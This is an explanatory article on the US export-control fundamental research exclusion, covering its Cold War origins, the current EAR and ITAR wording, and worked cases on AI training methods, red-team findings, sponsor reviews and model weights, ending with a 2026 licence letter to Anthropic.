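# The fundamental research exclusion in export law and how well it fits AI alignment and capabilities research

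## What do export controls cover, and why was open research left out?

Export controls let a government require a licence before goods, software or technical knowledge pass to foreign countries or foreign people. The United States has two main sets. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, cover items with both civilian and military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, are stricter and cover military items and related technical data. Both exclude some open research from control. The main provision for this in the EAR is the fundamental research exclusion, which places research results outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. The exclusion grew out of a Cold War dispute over lasers, microchips and Soviet visitors,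 and it now applies to papers on how to train, inspect and attack AI systems.

### An export can be a conversation

*Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), explains that "technology" in the EAR means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, or to install, maintain or repair it. The information can take any form, including drawings, formulae and speech.

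Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, sending an item out of the country is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a deemed export. A release can happen when a foreign person learns the technology by inspecting equipment, or when two people talk or write to each other. The University of Pittsburgh's guide to the rules gives a demonstration and an oral briefing as examples of exports in which nothing leaves the laboratory.

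Suppose an engineer at a US laboratory explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Canadian colleague in the laboratory's office. The colleague is in the US on a temporary work visa, so she is a foreign person, and the engineer has made a deemed export to Canada. If she had a green card or refugee status, she would not be a foreign person, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, and the conversation would not be an export. Under the EAR, only her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency counts, whereas under the ITAR the same conversation would be an export to every country where she has ever held either.

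BIS warns readers not to confuse being "subject to the EAR", meaning within the reach of the regulations, with needing a licence. Whether the engineer needed one depends largely on the technology's control list entry, a numbered category (ECCN) that specifies which items BIS controls, for what reason and to which destinations. An explanation that the engineer could freely give to a Canadian might require a licence if the listener came from somewhere else. Technology that is subject to the EAR but has no entry of its own falls into a residual class called EAR99, and most transfers of it need no licence.

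None of this applies if the process came out of fundamental research and the laboratory intends to publish it. The information is then not subject to the EAR, so nobody has to look up the entry or ask about the colleague's citizenship. The regulations also exclude published information, the content of university catalogue courses and information in open patents, among other things.

### Conferences and campuses, 1980 to 1982

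For most of their history, US export controls mainly covered goods. *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982) traces them from July 1940 through the Export Control Act of 1949 and the creation of the ITAR in 1954. The emphasis shifted in the mid-1970s, when a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that, except for weapons technology, the government should worry less about the products of technology and more about the know-how for designing and making them. In microelectronics, physicists were by then working alongside the engineers who wrote the production "recipes". Congress adopted the task force's argument in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which called for a list of militarily critical technologies that emphasized manufacturing know-how.

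Once export controls covered know-how, giving a scientific talk could count as an export. In February 1980 the government told the American Vacuum Society that it would need an export licence to admit Communist-bloc scientists to a conference on bubble memory, a magnetic form of computer storage. Physics Today reported the following year that the society had to "disinvite" several of them. That autumn the Commerce Department cautioned Cornell University about an East European visitor to its electrical engineering department. Cornell would have to guarantee that the visitor learned nothing that was not already public, and would need a licence to discuss any research sponsored by government or industry. The university thought these conditions were unenforceable and unfair to the visitor, and withdrew the invitation.

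In December 1980 the director of the Pentagon's programme on very high speed integrated circuits raised the possibility of using the EAR and the ITAR to regulate unclassified research data, and suggested limiting access to the research to US citizens and immigrants. The heads of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested. In a letter that Wallerstein quotes, they wrote that the only realistic way to contain such research was to classify the whole programme. They said this would defeat its own purpose, since most universities would not do classified work and most of their scientists would rather change fields.

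Officials were already using publication to decide what counted as open. According to Physics Today, the Commerce Department regarded a meeting as open if anyone could attend and the material had appeared, or would appear, in the open literature. FBI agents questioned two organisers of the Vacuum Society's national symposium in 1980 to find out whether it qualified. It went ahead because, unlike most of the society's meetings, it had published proceedings. The society wanted a broader rule that would exempt anything said at a meeting open to the public, whether or not proceedings were published.

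The largest confrontation came in August 1982 in San Diego, at the annual symposium of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers. The night before it opened, the Commerce Department warned the society's officers by telegram that some presentations might break the export rules, as Physics Today later recounted. The Defense Department blocked many of the papers, and their authors withdrew them. Wallerstein puts the number at more than 150 out of 626, a later National Academies list gives 100 out of 700, and a press report, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, gives more than 90 out of about 500. Wallerstein's figure is the most exact, and he wrote within weeks of the event, though he cautioned that he had not been able to verify every incident in his history. By any of these counts, officials stopped a substantial share of an unclassified scientific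 meeting at a few days' notice. Sakai, an affected physicist who taught at the University of Massachusetts, told the press that everything in his papers was either already in the open literature or came from his group's own experiment.

### The Corson report

A panel was already studying the problem by the time of San Diego. Defense Department officials and the National Academies, the private bodies that Congress chartered to advise the government on science, had set it up in March 1982 under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. Its 19 members included a former director of the National Security Agency and a former under secretary of defense. Intelligence officers briefed the whole panel at the secret level and six members at higher levels. The panel's charge listed cryptology, very high speed integrated circuits and artificial intelligence as fields it might examine.

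The panel published its findings that autumn in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report. It accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it with direct military uses, but found a strong consensus that very little had come from universities or open scientific communication. The panel recognized that this could change, because campus research was moving closer to application. Its members worried most about the practical know-how that visitors gain by working on a project for a long time rather than by reading the resulting paper.

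The panel weighed the uncertain benefit of controls against the harm it expected them to do. Controls would slow research, keep results from reaching American industry and the military, and make it harder to train scientists. They also could not keep information from a determined adversary for long, because the adversary had other channels, some of them beyond US jurisdiction. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", meaning that the country would be safer staying ahead than hiding what it had.

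In practice this meant leaving nearly all university research alone. The panel would allow restrictions only on a technology that met every one of four conditions:

- The field is moving fast, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- The technology has identifiable direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
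- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel recommended that the government consider classifying government-supported work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. That left a small "gray area" of work that met all four conditions but did not merit classification. For this work, the panel proposed written agreements with limited terms. The government could bar nationals of named countries from taking part directly in a project, and it could require researchers to send manuscripts to the funding agency at the same time as to the publisher. The agency would then have 60 days to ask for changes, but could not require them. The panel also recommended against using the EAR or the ITAR to deal with gray areas in government-funded university research.

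Controls kept growing anyway. In July 1984, Physics Today reported that two of the panel's former staff, Wallerstein and Lawrence McCray, had complained that the government had not built the "tall fences around narrow areas" that the panel advocated. They added that the government still had no reliable way to measure how much open scientific communication harmed national security, and was making policy on incomplete and possibly mistaken information.

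### National Security Decision Directive 189

President Reagan set the general policy on 21 September 1985 in the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), also called National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive applies to federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely with one another. The definition excludes proprietary research and "industrial development, design, production, and product utilization", whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

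The directive gives its reasons for openness in two short paragraphs. It first says that Eastern Bloc countries were acquiring American technology to strengthen their armed forces, and that university and federal laboratories were a small but significant target of their intelligence services. It then says that the American lead in science, which the White House called essential to economic and physical security, depended on creativity, which in turn depended on the free exchange of ideas. The directive cites the Corson panel's finding that open communication of fundamental research had played a minor part in the losses of technology, but warns that a more significant problem might develop as government, universities and industry worked more closely together.

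Under the policy, the products of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies control the research by classifying it. An agency must decide whether the work should be classified before it awards a grant or contract, and must review its awards periodically. If it does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

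The directive leaves no room for the Corson panel's gray area. An agency either classifies a project, with the expense and exclusion that entails, or leaves the researchers free. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a November 1985 editorial in Physics Today, called the directive a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved but that a closer reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. The directive's closing exception matters here because export controls rest on statutes, so the directive could not by itself take research out of the EAR. Researchers also needed an exclusion in the regulations.

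### From policy to regulation

Later administrations kept the directive. In November 2001, with a review of technology controls about to start, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice assured a policy council concerned about export controls and basic research that the directive "shall remain in effect" in the meantime (*Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*, 2001). The Pentagon issued clarifying guidance in 2008 and again in May 2010, when Ashton Carter, then an under secretary, signed *Fundamental Research* (Department of Defense, 2010). Carter called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" of control and told officials not to structure unclassified fundamental research awards so that they fell under export controls or limits on foreign researchers. Exceptions were to be extremely rare and need high-level approval. However, while the directive makes an exception only for restrictions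 in statutes, Carter's memorandum also makes one for those in regulations and executive orders, which the executive branch can write itself.

The present wording of the exclusion dates from June 2016, when BIS rewrote several definitions in the EAR to bring them closer to those in the ITAR. In its proposal, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS described the changes as clarification and kept its long-standing position that published information and the results of fundamental research lie outside the controls. But the definition now in force differs from Reagan's. BIS added mathematics to science and engineering. The definition requires that the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, whereas Reagan's contrasted fundamental research with industrial development and design. It also doesn't mention federal money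 or universities. A company's laboratory can therefore do fundamental research in the sense of the EAR, which matters for AI because companies do so much of the leading work.

The old worry about leaking know-how has returned, this time with China as the rival. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, lists AI among the technologies in which the United States must keep a military advantage, but also states that efforts to protect sensitive science should not unduly slow innovation. According to FYI's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, the strategy also increases restrictions on passing know-how to China in AI, semiconductors and several other fields.

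### Where AI research strains the rule

A working AI model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of its computations, and model weights, which are the numbers learned from data. A training method is any procedure for setting or adjusting the weights, including how developers choose data and reward good answers. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals and keep to the limits their developers intend. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model and how that produces its behaviour. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do harmful or forbidden things so that its developers can fix the weakness.

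Any of this work can produce capability uplift, meaning that its publication increases what other people can do. General uplift improves AI systems across the board. For example, a method for getting a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful for every other purpose. Misuse uplift helps someone cause harm. A red-teaming paper that describes an attack precisely enough for developers to fix the flaw may also enable a reader to repeat the attack. A paper's purpose does not determine how much uplift it gives, and a single paper can improve safety while giving both kinds of uplift.

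The fundamental research exclusion depends on whether the researchers are free to publish and intend to, not on what their results would enable a reader to do. Two alignment teams could make the same discovery, one at a university that plans to post it online and one at a company that plans to keep it private. Only the company's result would be subject to the EAR, however much or little uplift the discovery gives.

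The Corson panel's four conditions concerned what a technology could do and how soon. The 1985 directive left that judgement to the agency funding the research, which could classify the work if it looked dangerous. A private AI laboratory that funds its own research has no such agency. If it intends to publish, the exclusion applies without anyone in government considering what the paper makes possible.

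## When does an AI research result qualify for the exclusion, and when does it lose it?

Two sections of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734) take research results out of the EAR. Section 734.8 is the fundamental research exclusion, and section 734.7 covers published information, including drafts intended for publication. A result needs to satisfy only one of them. For example, BIS explained in a 2016 set of questions and answers that a doctoral thesis does not count as published if readers cannot readily find it in the university library. Its author may still send it to a colleague overseas without a licence if the research qualified under section 734.8.

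The 2016 wording of the exclusion appears to be still in force. BIS has not amended 734.8 since June 2016, and it last amended 734.7 in April 2024. In November 2026 it amended Part 734 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule about exports of AI chips and the foreign data centres that rent out their computing power. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor the list of changes in a law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions 734.7 or 734.8.

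### What section 734.8 excludes

Paragraph (a) of the section covers technology and software that arise during fundamental research or result from it, provided that they are "intended to be published". It therefore includes methods and unfinished findings as well as final results. BIS proposed in 2015 to mention only technology, but it added software because it agreed with 32 commenters who argued that researchers may write up a finding in a natural language or a computer language. Much AI research consists of code, so the narrower wording would have left out a large part of it.

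Physical objects never qualify for the exclusion. Two commenters asked BIS to add them, and it refused because, it said, the policy behind the exclusion applies only to technology and software. BIS gives the example of a British university and an American university that study the Marburg virus together, with no limits on publication. The two teams may discuss their methods and results freely, but the American university needs a licence to send virus samples to Britain.

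Paragraph (c) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics that meets two conditions. People in the field ordinarily publish results of that kind and share them widely, and the team has not agreed to any restrictions meant to protect proprietary information or national security. BIS dropped the 1985 directive's contrast with industrial development but maintains that its definition has the same scope as the directive's. It reasoned that the core of the concept is publication without restriction, and that defining basic and applied research separately would add words without changing any outcome.

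This leaves some doubt about AI companies. Tuning a training method for an employer's next model is close to industrial development. If the exclusion's scope has not changed since 1985, one could argue that such work was never fundamental research, even if the engineers publish it. Under the current wording, the test is whether work of that kind is ordinarily published and whether these engineers are free to publish it. The second reading has more support, since BIS's answers about company laboratories depend on freedom to publish, not on how close the work is to a product.

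Under paragraph (b), researchers intend to publish a result "to the extent that" they are free to publish it without restriction, so a sincere plan to publish is not enough if somebody else can stop it. The phrase also allows some of a project's results to qualify when others do not, so a team can hold back one appendix without bringing the rest of the paper under the EAR. Researchers must also intend to publish, not just be free to. When a company scientist asked about results that her employer had already cleared, BIS answered that they were outside the EAR if she was free to publish them and intended to. Research intended for publication counts "whether it is ever accepted by scientific journals or not", according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

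### Reviews before publication

Many researchers have to show a paper to someone before they release it. Section 734.8 lists three kinds of prepublication review that leave the exclusion intact:

- A review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily.
- A review by a sponsor solely to make sure that the paper does not reveal proprietary information that the sponsor supplied.
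- A review of work by scientists at a federal agency or a federally funded research centre, under whatever appropriate system the agency or centre has set up.

A sponsor may review a paper before publication to protect patents or its own data, but the review must be "solely" for those purposes. BIS considered a case in which the sponsor would also decide whether to keep the new results as trade secrets. The research then no longer qualifies for the exclusion, even if the sponsor could not keep the results secret without the researcher's voluntary cooperation.

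None of these reviews is a check for danger, except where a federal agency or centre includes one in its own system. Suppose an AI company or a charitable funder reads every safety paper for details that could help an attacker, and can withhold them. The researchers are not free to publish until the reviewer clears the paper, so on BIS's reasoning their results are subject to the EAR until then. The reviewer's motive makes no difference, because BIS applies the rule to decisions to restrict publication "regardless of the source of the decision".

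The EAR treat government reviews more leniently. If researchers voluntarily submit their work to the US government for review, it counts as intended for publication once they release it in line with the review and any controls that follow. Government-funded work under specific national security controls also qualifies if the researchers have satisfied the controls and are then free to publish. Such controls include limits on foreigners' participation and a government right to withhold permission to publish. A contract clause that merely mentions the export laws, or reminds researchers that the government may classify their work, is not such a control.

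BIS gives the example of a Defense Department contract that allows officials 90 days to review papers and a say in which foreign nationals join the project. Researchers who follow those terms need not worry about violating the EAR. If they violate the terms by sharing results, they lose the exclusion and risk criminal penalties under the EAR as well as a claim for breach of contract.

One commenter on the 2015 proposal objected that the government could restrict research it funds only by classifying it. The 1985 directive took the same position, except where statutes provided otherwise. In 2016 BIS rejected the comment as "incorrect". It said that it can control unclassified technology for national security or foreign policy reasons, and that government-funded research that doesn't meet the terms of 734.8 remains subject to the EAR whether or not it is classified.

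### Published information and shared drafts

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites all satisfy this. Copyright is not a restriction of the relevant kind, so an author who keeps the copyright in a paper or a program has still published it. (Certain encryption software and computer files for making guns stay under control even after publication.)

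BIS treats an invitation-only conference as open if the organisers choose people for their scientific competence and let them take notes. If the organisers forbid notes altogether, the conference is not open, and talks there do not count as published. AI safety researchers who hold a closed workshop under a no-notes rule would therefore have to rely on 734.8 for anything new they say, which requires that they be free to publish it and intend to.

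The section also covers drafts. Researchers may send a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or other "representation of knowledge" to co-authors, editors and reviewers at home or abroad, to organisers of open conferences, and to other researchers doing fundamental research, if they intend it to become public once it is accepted for publication or presentation. If an American emails an unfinished paper on reward design to a co-author in Beijing and they intend to publish it, the paper is not subject to the EAR. If they planned to keep the method to themselves, the email would be an export of technology subject to the EAR.

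Teaching has its own broad exclusion. BIS told a professor of microchip design that he could describe recent, unpublished laboratory results in a graduate course listed in the catalogue, whatever countries the students came from. The exclusion does not cover a company's proprietary course on machine tools.

### Losing the exclusion and getting it back

A result can lose the exclusion after qualifying for it. Under a note to 734.8, technology or software in the results becomes subject to the EAR once a "researcher, institution or company" decides to restrict its release. BIS gives proprietary research as one example. Another is a scientist voluntarily cutting findings from a paper because of security concerns, in which case only those findings lose the exclusion.

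A result that loses the exclusion does not lose it retroactively. If a researcher described a finding to a visiting Iranian colleague in March, while she still planned to publish it, and decided in May to keep it secret, she did nothing wrong in March. Before telling another foreign visitor about it in June, she has to find out whether she needs a licence. A result can qualify again if the restrictions on it expire or are lifted and the researchers still intend to publish.

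BIS says that the EAR "do not restrict your ability to publish information". They do not cover technology that the transaction in question makes public. As a commenter on the 2015 proposal pointed out, technology that is subject to the EAR therefore stops being subject to them when its owner publishes it. Another commenter called internet posting a loophole, since the website could be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for the posting. A third warned of intentional abuse. BIS nonetheless confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR.

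An AI company that has kept a training method secret for two years could therefore post an unclassified description of it on its public website without a licence, even though it might have needed one the day before to explain the method to a single foreign engineer. Contracts and secrecy laws may still forbid the posting, and BIS adds that other laws deal with people who post information that isn't theirs.

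### Inputs, equipment and the sponsor's secrets

The exclusion covers the results of research. Under another note to 734.8, technology or software already subject to the EAR remains subject to them when it is given to researchers for a fundamental research project. BIS first proposed a longer note that denied the exclusion to information, equipment and software used as inputs unless they had come from earlier fundamental research. Six commenters complained that it arbitrarily narrowed the 1985 policy. The final note is shorter but rests on the same principle that information nobody intends to publish does not become exempt because it is used in an open project.

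The terms on which research inputs are shared can determine whether the EAR apply to them. BIS gives the example of a company that wants to share proprietary information with a university group that includes a Chinese scientist. If the agreement lets the university publish that information freely, the EAR do not apply to the sharing. If the two sides have agreed not to publish it, the company must determine whether it needs a licence before sharing it, and BIS advises the company to ask the university about the nationality of everyone who will have access.

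The exclusion does not change the status of equipment either. A laboratory that publishes all its work may still need a licence to ship an AI server to a partner abroad. But letting a foreign student use a machine releases controlled technology only if the student learns that technology from it, for example by inspecting the machine closely enough to see how to build one.

### Company laboratories

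BIS presumes that research at an accredited American university is fundamental, though evidence of restrictions can overturn the presumption. Companies get no presumption, but they can qualify on the same terms. BIS identifies fundamental research by the type of research and "particularly the intent and freedom to publish it", not by the institution, and says that it takes place in industry and federal laboratories as well as universities.

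A corporate scientist working on high-powered lasers asked whether she could compare results with a Vietnamese colleague before publishing them. Her employer reviewed all papers before publication. BIS replied that the information is subject to the EAR if the company reviews papers so that it can withhold results. If the review is only to protect patents or proprietary information that the company supplied, the results may qualify for the exclusion. Once the company has cleared them and she intends to publish, she may discuss them freely.

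If an AI company requires employees to get permission before they publish, and sometimes refuses it, its researchers' findings are subject to the EAR from the moment they arise until the company clears them. During that time, explaining a finding to a colleague from abroad is a deemed export, even if both work in the same building and the paper comes out a month later. The same conversation at a university without such a review would not be a deemed export. The difference matters in practice only if the finding needs a licence for that colleague's country, and technology with no control list entry of its own usually does not need one.

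### The narrower ITAR version

The ITAR exempt fundamental research as one kind of public-domain information. As of February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* requires that research to take place "at accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S." A company laboratory therefore cannot use this exemption for military research, even if it publishes freely. It would have to show that the information was in the public domain in another way, such as through a bookstore, a public library, a patent office or a release that the responsible government agency approved.

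The ITAR also differ from the EAR on conferences. Distribution at an open conference counts under the ITAR only if the conference is in the United States, while BIS accepts conferences anywhere under the EAR. University research is not fundamental under the ITAR if the government funds it and applies specific access or dissemination controls to the results. Under the EAR, the results qualify once the researchers have satisfied the controls. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory takes a cautious approach to both sets of rules and tells its staff that, for their research to qualify, they must not have accepted citizenship limits on who may join the team. The EAR mention such limits only as an example of government national security controls.

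University export officers read the campus requirement literally. *Fundamental Research Exclusion Outside of the U.S.A* (2014), from the Association of University Export Control Officers, advises that ITAR-related research done off an American campus is protected only if the results are already public. It also warns that "defense services", meaning help to foreign persons with the design, testing or use of a military item, could need approval even if they draw only on public information. This is twelve-year-old advice from practitioners, not a ruling, but the ITAR still contains the campus requirement.

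Officials once hoped to bring the two sets of rules together. In 2015 the State Department proposed its own new definition of fundamental research, and eleven commenters told BIS that the gap between the two agencies' standards for prepublication review would make compliance difficult. State put off its revision, and BIS went ahead with its own. Most AI papers do not concern military items, so the difference will not affect them. But a professor who develops a target-recognition system for a missile while on sabbatical in London could not rely on the ITAR's fundamental research clause, even if she planned to publish everything.

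### Working with organisations on the Entity List

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, including universities and technology companies, that may receive some or all items subject to the EAR only under licence. BIS has said that American researchers can still write a paper with someone who works at a listed organisation. Information resulting from fundamental research is not subject to the EAR, so a collaboration that stays within fundamental research "cannot be subject to the Entity List's licensing requirements and policies".

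If the work involves exporting an item that is subject to the EAR and falls outside 734.8, the partners may need a licence, depending on the organisation's entry on the list. Suppose an American group and a listed Chinese university study how language models store facts, and both intend to publish. The Americans may share their results and the code they wrote along the way, but they can't assume the same about a server, a sponsor's confidential data or a technique they have decided not to publish. Losing the exclusion matters more here than usual, because an entry can require a licence even for EAR99 items, the residual class that seldom needs one elsewhere. The answer also concerns only the EAR, and other rules, such as Treasury Department sanctions, are separate.

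BIS acknowledges that open collaboration carries risk. It told an American scientist that he could probably brief a visiting Chinese expert on unpublished ceramics research without a licence, but that he should assume someone would later debrief the visitor about anything of military value.

### Seven questions in order

Put together, the rules yield a sequence of questions that a researcher in the United States can ask about any result under the EAR:

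1. Is it information or software? Equipment and materials never qualify as research results.
2. Is it already public, will this transfer make it public, or is it a draft on its way to publication? If so, 734.7 normally takes it out of the EAR and the inquiry is over.
3. Did the research produce it? Whatever someone else supplied for the project keeps its own status.
4. Is this the kind of research whose results ordinarily get published and shared?
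5. Are the researchers free to publish it, with no outside check beyond the permitted reviews?
6. Do they still intend to publish this particular part?
7. If any of the previous four answers is no, the result is subject to the EAR. Does it then need a licence for this country, recipient and use?

The following cases cover only whether a result is subject to the EAR, which does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence. People often skip the last step, checking whether a licence is required, and treat a result that has lost the exclusion as if it were forbidden to foreigners.

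#### A student's preprint with open code

A doctoral student finds a way to identify the parts of a language model that detect false statements. She plans to post her paper and code online, and no sponsor has any say in it. Both are outside the EAR even before she posts them. She can discuss the work with foreign students in her laboratory, send the draft to a co-author in Shanghai and ask a stranger in Moscow for comments, if she intends to publish what she shares. The paper stays outside the EAR even if every journal rejects it. Once she posts it, 734.7 covers it as well. She should be more careful if a company gave her confidential access to an unreleased model, because what she learned about the model from the company is an input to her research, not a result of it.

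#### A training method held back for six months

A company finds a cheaper way to train models to reason and tells its researchers to wait six months before publishing, so that competitors cannot copy it. The company could argue that it always intended to publish and that a delay is not a restriction. BIS did remove the words "or delay" from its 2015 proposal, after a commenter pointed out that papers are often late for reasons unrelated to "the content or sensitivity of research results".

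The company's delay, though, is entirely about the content. The researchers are not free to publish, for proprietary reasons, and the allowance for patent review doesn't apply because the company is protecting its lead, not a patent. The method is therefore subject to the EAR for those six months. It qualifies for the exclusion again when the company lifts the restriction, and it counts as published when the paper appears. If the paper had been six months late only because the researchers wrote slowly, the method would have been outside the EAR throughout.

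#### A red-team finding withheld as dangerous

Testers find a prompt that makes several companies' models give detailed help with cyberattacks. They publish a paper that describes the weakness in general terms but leaves out the prompt. This is very close to BIS's example of a scientist who voluntarily removes sensitive material from a paper. If the prompt counts as technology or software at all, it becomes subject to the EAR when the testers decide to withhold it, but the rest of the paper does not.

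If the testers then send the prompt to a foreign developer to warn it that its model has the flaw, they would be exporting something subject to the EAR and should check whether it needs a licence. They would not have needed to check if they had intended to publish the prompt in full, or if they had sent it before deciding to withhold it.

#### A grant with a sponsor's approval

A company funds university research on robots that learn from video, under a contract that requires its approval before any paper is published. The professor has accepted this restriction and so is not free to publish, even though the company has never refused a paper and its staff assure the professor that they never will. The usual presumption for university research therefore fails, and the results are subject to the EAR until the company approves them for release.

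Stony Brook University warns its researchers about contract terms that let a sponsor approve, deny or indefinitely delay publication, and asks them to consult its research security office before they accept any. Replacing such terms with a 60-day period for the sponsor to ask for the removal of its own confidential information and to file patents would usually solve the problem, and the results could then qualify from the beginning.

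#### A study that uses a sponsor's controlled data

Suppose a chipmaker gives a university group confidential design data to study why large training runs fail. The contract allows the group to publish its findings, and the chipmaker may review the papers only to check that they do not reveal its data. The findings are outside the EAR, but the data are not, because the chipmaker has kept the right to withhold them from publication. Before a foreign student sees the data, someone must check whether she needs a licence for them. BIS likewise says that foreign graduate students need no licence for fundamental research if the information that researchers receive for the project "is also intended to be published".

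The group could end up with a student who is allowed to hear all the results but not to see the data behind them. The chipmaker could prevent this by letting the group publish the data too, but a company with valuable designs has little reason to do so.

#### Model weights released with a paper

If a laboratory trains a model for a research paper and puts the weights on a public website where anyone can download and share them, the weights are published, and section 734.7 excludes them from the EAR. Before the release, section 734.8 excludes them if they came from fundamental research and the laboratory was free to publish them and intended to. That protection does not depend on whether BIS lists model weights as a controlled item. BIS gave some model weights their own entry in January 2025 and removed it in the November 2026 rule.

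Publishing a paper about a model does not publish the model's weights, because publication applies only to the particular technology or software that the public can get. Weights that a laboratory keeps to itself are subject to the EAR. Weights that it gives only to vetted applicants who promise not to pass them on are likely subject to the EAR too, since the laboratory has restricted further dissemination.

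Some developers let anyone download and redistribute their weights but forbid certain uses, such as weapons development. The regulation refers to restrictions on dissemination, not on use, so these weights probably count as published. BIS's answers on copyright and property rights support this reading, but they do not address such licences.

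## Which AI research would need a licence if the exclusion did not apply?

Very little AI research would need a licence for most foreign recipients, because BIS's control list barely mentions AI methods. But BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter without warning. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did this to Anthropic for two of its models.

### Methods without an entry

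A training algorithm is information for developing a model. The algorithm falls into EAR99, the residual class, if the control list has no entry for the model and the algorithm is not needed for some other listed item. EAR99 technology needs a licence mainly when it is going to an embargoed country or an organisation on the Entity List, or is intended for a forbidden use such as making weapons of mass destruction. An American company can therefore usually explain an unpublished interpretability technique to a German or Chinese engineer without a licence.

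No entry names alignment techniques, interpretability tools or general training algorithms. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export control law had been applied to AI almost entirely through rules for the chip market. BIS came closest to listing a training method in January 2020, when it temporarily listed certain software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial imagery. That entry described one kind of product in detail and did not cover neural networks in general.

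AI research is more likely to need a licence because it deals with a subject such as advanced chips or cyberattacks than because it involves AI. Suppose a team finds a way to train models faster by changing the design of an advanced chip. Its notes on the chip may be technology for a listed item, even if its notes on the training method are EAR99. Licence requirements for advanced chips also cover related software and technology, as Morrison Foerster pointed out in its briefing on the November 2026 rule. Some tools for conducting cyberattacks are also listed, so an unpublished method for building them could need a licence whether or not it uses a language model.

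### The one entry for AI models

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a briefing by the law firm Akin, the rule extended the controls on advanced chips and added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) if training had taken at least 10^26 computing operations. It did not list the methods used to produce those weights.

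Published weights were exempt however much computing was used to train them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticised the exemption for leaving most open-source AI development outside the controls. But the exemption was consistent with the rest of the EAR, which does not cover published technology.

The rule also covered models trained on rented machines. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains BIS would presume that certain cloud computing services led to an unauthorised export of the resulting model. If a cloud company let a Chinese customer train a very large model, BIS could thus treat the company as having exported the weights, even though the customer had made them.

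None of this took practical effect. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded the rule, writing that it "has never been enforced".

BIS included the rescission in its new rule, which restricts remote access to computing power by controlling chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre starts serving such companies after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners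 and operators of data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get one.

Suppose an American laboratory publishes a new training method, and a Chinese company wants to reproduce it on a large cluster of American chips in Malaysia. The company can read and use the paper freely, but the data centre needs a licence to rent the cluster to the company. The November rule limits who can apply a published method at scale, but it does not restrict publication.

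### The letter of 12 June 2026

BIS can require a licence even without a list entry by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a named item or transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, with no public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a broader public rule.

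Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

On Friday afternoon the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an individual licence before exporting either model, or transferring it abroad, to any foreign national anywhere in the world. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter and carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

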